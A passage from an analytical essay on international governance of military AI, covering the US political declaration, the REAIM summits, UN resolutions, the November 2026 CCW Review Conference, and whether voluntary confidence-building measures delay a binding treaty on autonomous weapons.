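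The declaration's most useful measures concern reliability. An endorsing state should define what each system is for, test it for that use, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. But each state decides what counts as rigorous testing and does not have to report the results. The February version also included a provision that states should keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped it.

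States that endorsed the declaration met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn the declaration since, but it has pulled back from related efforts. It voted for the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and against the 2025 one, a change that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the new administration. The other endorsers can carry on without American leadership because the measures apply to their own forces. American practice may also still match parts of the declaration, since the June 2026 memorandum ordered standard testing methods. However, the declaration is now a weaker signal to rivals because the position of the United States, which wrote it, is in doubt.

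### The REAIM summits, from The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners take part, and each summit has produced a voluntary document. According to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, 58 signatories endorsed the Call to Action from the first summit, and 63 endorsed the Blueprint for Action agreed at the second, in Seoul in September 2024. China endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint.

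The Seoul text is the only one of the four in the table that clearly covers explainability. It says relevant staff should be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs, but it doesn't specify how well.

Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of the 80 states signed its recommendations, which ask governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail. According to press reports, neither the United States nor China signed. The comparison with Seoul is slightly unfair because HCSS counted signatories a year after that summit, which left time for states to sign late, but late signatures don't easily explain a drop from 63 to 35.

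Governments may also be losing interest in forums outside the United Nations. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations that UNIDIR ran for the summit's organisers in 2025. Many states said they would rather hold talks between governments at the UN. They also reported progress at home since 2024, such as in defence AI strategies, procurement and legal reviews. Afina credits regional dialogue for some of this, which may be right, but the governments reported this progress themselves, and many were probably writing strategies anyway.

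### What the General Assembly has voted for

General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, but they pass by majority vote, so a single opponent can't stop them. In December 2024 the assembly voted to ask the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, by 159 to 2 with five abstentions according to HCSS. Only 31 governments sent their views, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. That would help explain why AI that only advises commanders has received less diplomatic attention, although far more forces can use it.

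UN Secretary-General António Guterres's June 2025 report lists eleven priorities that states named for future talks, including transparency and confidence-building measures. He encouraged states to develop such measures within their own regions and asked them to set up a dedicated process on military AI.

The assembly took a small step towards this in December 2025. Resolution 80/58, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with five abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution called for little beyond a factual summary of the talks, which UNODA was to send to the assembly's disarmament committee.

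Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that discussions among UN members in June 2026 covered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants agreed on little except that they should keep talking. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the United States did not attend.

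On 30 October 2026 the disarmament committee adopted a resolution that schedules structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. That July, *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from GCSP, a training and research centre in Geneva, had argued that the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, though the reluctance of the great powers would make this difficult.

A third resolution, in 2025, called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also asked states to develop confidence-building measures, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The United Nations record shows 118 states in favour and nine against, including Britain, France, Russia and the United States. Yet in 2022 Britain, France and the United States had publicly committed to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to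 other parts of the resolution, which also mentioned the total elimination of these weapons, but governments still seem more comfortable with pledges they write themselves.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what should follow the expert group's report. According to Jurist, they gave the group a two-year mandate to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

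The group's current mandate goes slightly further than its 2023 mandate, which covered only "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group now has to write the instrument itself, but the nature of that instrument is still undecided.

Several groups of states wanted different things:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol.
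- The United States preferred voluntary norms.
- Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons.
- Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report.

European governments agree more on holding negotiations than on what those negotiations should produce. In September 2025, 42 parties, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, said they were ready to negotiate an instrument but did not say whether it should be binding. Britain and Poland did not join the statement. Switzerland joined it, presided over the conference and called the outcome a "significant step forward".

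Counts of the treaty's supporters measure different things. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that over 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. These included 66 CCW parties, just over half of all parties to the convention. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published during the conference, gave a larger figure. Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, so some of them might accept a treaty without pressing for one.

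The CCW adopts texts by consensus, so even near-unanimous support would not be enough. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. Governments don't decide independently, and most small states would hesitate to block a text alone, but Russia and the United States have shown that they will.

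Reactions to the compromise depended on what people had hoped for. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling it a "significant achievement" but accepting that others might see the glass as half empty. Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not clearly authorised treaty negotiations.

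### UNIDIR's new forum and the influence of industry

UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026. It planned to launch a forum on military AI within the centre on 22 October for governments, companies and researchers. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), another Associated Press report, says that Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States all helped fund the centre. Russia and the United States had voted against the General Assembly's military AI resolution less than a year earlier. Funding research doesn't commit a government to anything, but few venues are funded by all five countries, and their experts could use this one to work out details such as what counts as an AI incident.

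UNIDIR is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies. Its director, Robin Geiss, argues that companies' choices in design and development determine whether military AI is reliable, predictable and able to operate lawfully. It is sensible to focus on companies because the CCW group's final report no longer refers to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch, and a ministry that buys a finished model has little influence over its training data.

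Companies consulted on the rules may shape them to suit themselves. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that consultation can become undue influence over policies and standards. Governments insist that they still make the decisions, but SIPRI points out that formal control does not make a decision independent. Officials also need enough knowledge to question what companies tell them. If a drone manufacturer tells a working group that testing in snow is impractical, an official with no engineers to consult can't tell whether that is true or whether the company wants to avoid publishing a bad score.

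Small states are the most exposed to this because they have the fewest engineers. Funding is another possible channel of influence, and Afina's report lists Microsoft among the supporters of UNIDIR's security and technology programme. Nothing suggests that this support has affected UNIDIR's advice. But if UNIDIR wants governments to trust the guidelines, it should publish who commented on the drafts and what changed as a result.

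### Do confidence-building measures compete with a treaty?

Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, say that confidence-building measures can complement law but can't replace it. Britain argues that even a treaty would need them. These positions are compatible, although the two sides disagree about whether a treaty is needed. Russia and Türkiye value the measures whether or not a treaty follows.

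Pakistan's point is strongest for the ban that the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Only a ban would rule out a drone whose behaviour nobody can predict. A state could field one even if it published its legal review procedure, notified its neighbours of every patrol and answered the hotline within minutes.

But the ban would also support Britain's argument. Other states cannot see whether a commander understands a weapon and have no proven way to inspect its software, so they would have to judge compliance largely from what a state disclosed about its tests, training and reviews. Treaties can make such disclosure compulsory, as the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines does by requiring each member to report its stockpiles within 180 days and update the report every year.

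Russia voted against both the 2024 and the 2025 resolutions on military AI, which asked states only to share views. These votes give little sign that it supports voluntary measures. However, Russia objects to parallel talks outside the CCW, so it might accept the same measures within the CCW, where it has a veto.

### What happened in other fields

Voluntary measures could delay a treaty by letting governments appear to act, which would reduce the pressure for one. In other fields, some voluntary measures developed into binding rules, while others remain the only measures in place.

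| Field | Voluntary step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Military exercises in Europe | 1975: advance notice of large exercises | 1986: inspections that a host could not refuse. 1990: treaty limits on tanks and other weapons |
| Nuclear accidents | 1985: guidelines on warning other countries | 1986: a treaty, after Chernobyl |
| Anti-personnel mines | Early 1990s: national halts to exports | 1997: a treaty without China, Russia or the United States |
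| Biological weapons | 1986: annual information forms | 2001: talks on inspections collapsed. The forms continue |
| Cyber operations | 2015: eleven norms for states | 2025: agreement on a permanent forum, still no treaty on state conduct |

The European case is the best evidence that voluntary measures can prepare states for binding rules. The notices agreed in 1975 covered exercises of more than 25,000 troops and relied heavily on goodwill. In 1986 states lowered the threshold to 13,000 and doubled the notice period from 21 days to 42. The Soviet Union also accepted foreign inspectors on its territory, which it had refused for decades. A decade of notices had given officers some practice, but Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 probably mattered more.

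Nuclear accident reporting is the closest parallel to the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification five months after the explosion. They could move so fast partly because the drafters started from voluntary guidelines that experts had already written. The treaty does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the main nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. An AI treaty prompted by a civilian disaster might also leave out weapons.

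In biology, voluntary forms outlasted an attempt at stronger rules. States spent six years negotiating a protocol with inspections, and the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and company secrets. Those objections would have applied with or without the forms, so the forms probably did not cause the failure, though they may have made it easier to accept.

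Cyber norms better fit the worry that voluntary measures delay binding rules, since states have discussed how to apply them for over a decade without making them binding. But there the roles are partly reversed. Russia has long called for a binding treaty on information security, while the United States and its allies prefer voluntary norms. Governments seem to choose between law and voluntary measures according to their interests in each field, so the voluntary measures themselves are unlikely to determine whether binding rules follow.

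Five cases can't settle whether voluntary measures delay binding rules, and we can't know what would have happened in 1986 without the voluntary guidelines. In every successful case, something else changed first, such as a disaster, a new leader or a decision by willing states to proceed without the rest.

That last route began in the CCW. In November 2006 its Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and they adopted a treaty 18 months later. China, Russia and the United States have never joined it. States can also leave such treaties. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

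The CCW can sometimes produce binding rules. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The Pentagon had renounced such lasers a month earlier, so the ban required little change from it. American forces are now investing heavily in autonomous weapons, so a ban on those would not be as easy to agree on.

### Are voluntary measures delaying a treaty on military AI?

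Treaty opponents would have reason to promote voluntary measures if they were using them to stall, but Russia has mostly voted against them. The American record is mixed. The United States opposed a voluntary UN process and skipped its first meeting, but later argued for voluntary norms in November 2026. Voluntary pledges have not satisfied the treaty's supporters either. Austria endorsed the American declaration in 2023 and still helped lead the campaign for binding rules.

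Waiting for consensus has had a clearer delaying effect. Bruun and colleagues observed that the CCW group's three-year mandate made states cautious in other forums because they wanted to see what the group would produce. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6 but, unlike the previous resolution, called no new meeting. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows that support remained about as high in 2026. The group's new mandate gives those governments a reason to wait until the end of 2028.

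The undecided legal form may also weaken the text. A state that fears a binding protocol will want softer wording in case the text becomes one, and the consensus rule lets it block anything stronger. Supporters of binding rules could then give up strong wording and still get only a voluntary framework. An early example may have been the removal of predictability and explainability from the September 2026 report, when the text's legal form was still undecided.

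The supporters could get around a veto by negotiating outside the UN, as Norway's group did, or by asking the General Assembly to open talks by majority vote. The assembly did this for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel would similarly leave out some of the states most likely to use such weapons. It could still bind arms suppliers and allies that joined, and it would settle whether an unexplainable weapon is unlawful for its members.

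Delaying measures that need no treaty also does harm. Two navies can agree on a stop signal for self-steering vessels without settling whether humanitarian law requires human control. If they put off the signal until 2028 to protect the case for a treaty, they help that case very little and leave their captains for two more years without a rule for what to do when a vessel keeps coming. A general code of conduct for autonomous weapons is a harder case because it would cover much of the same ground as the protocol. Treaty supporters have good reason to refuse a code presented as the final result, and to accept one only if the talks on a protocol continue.
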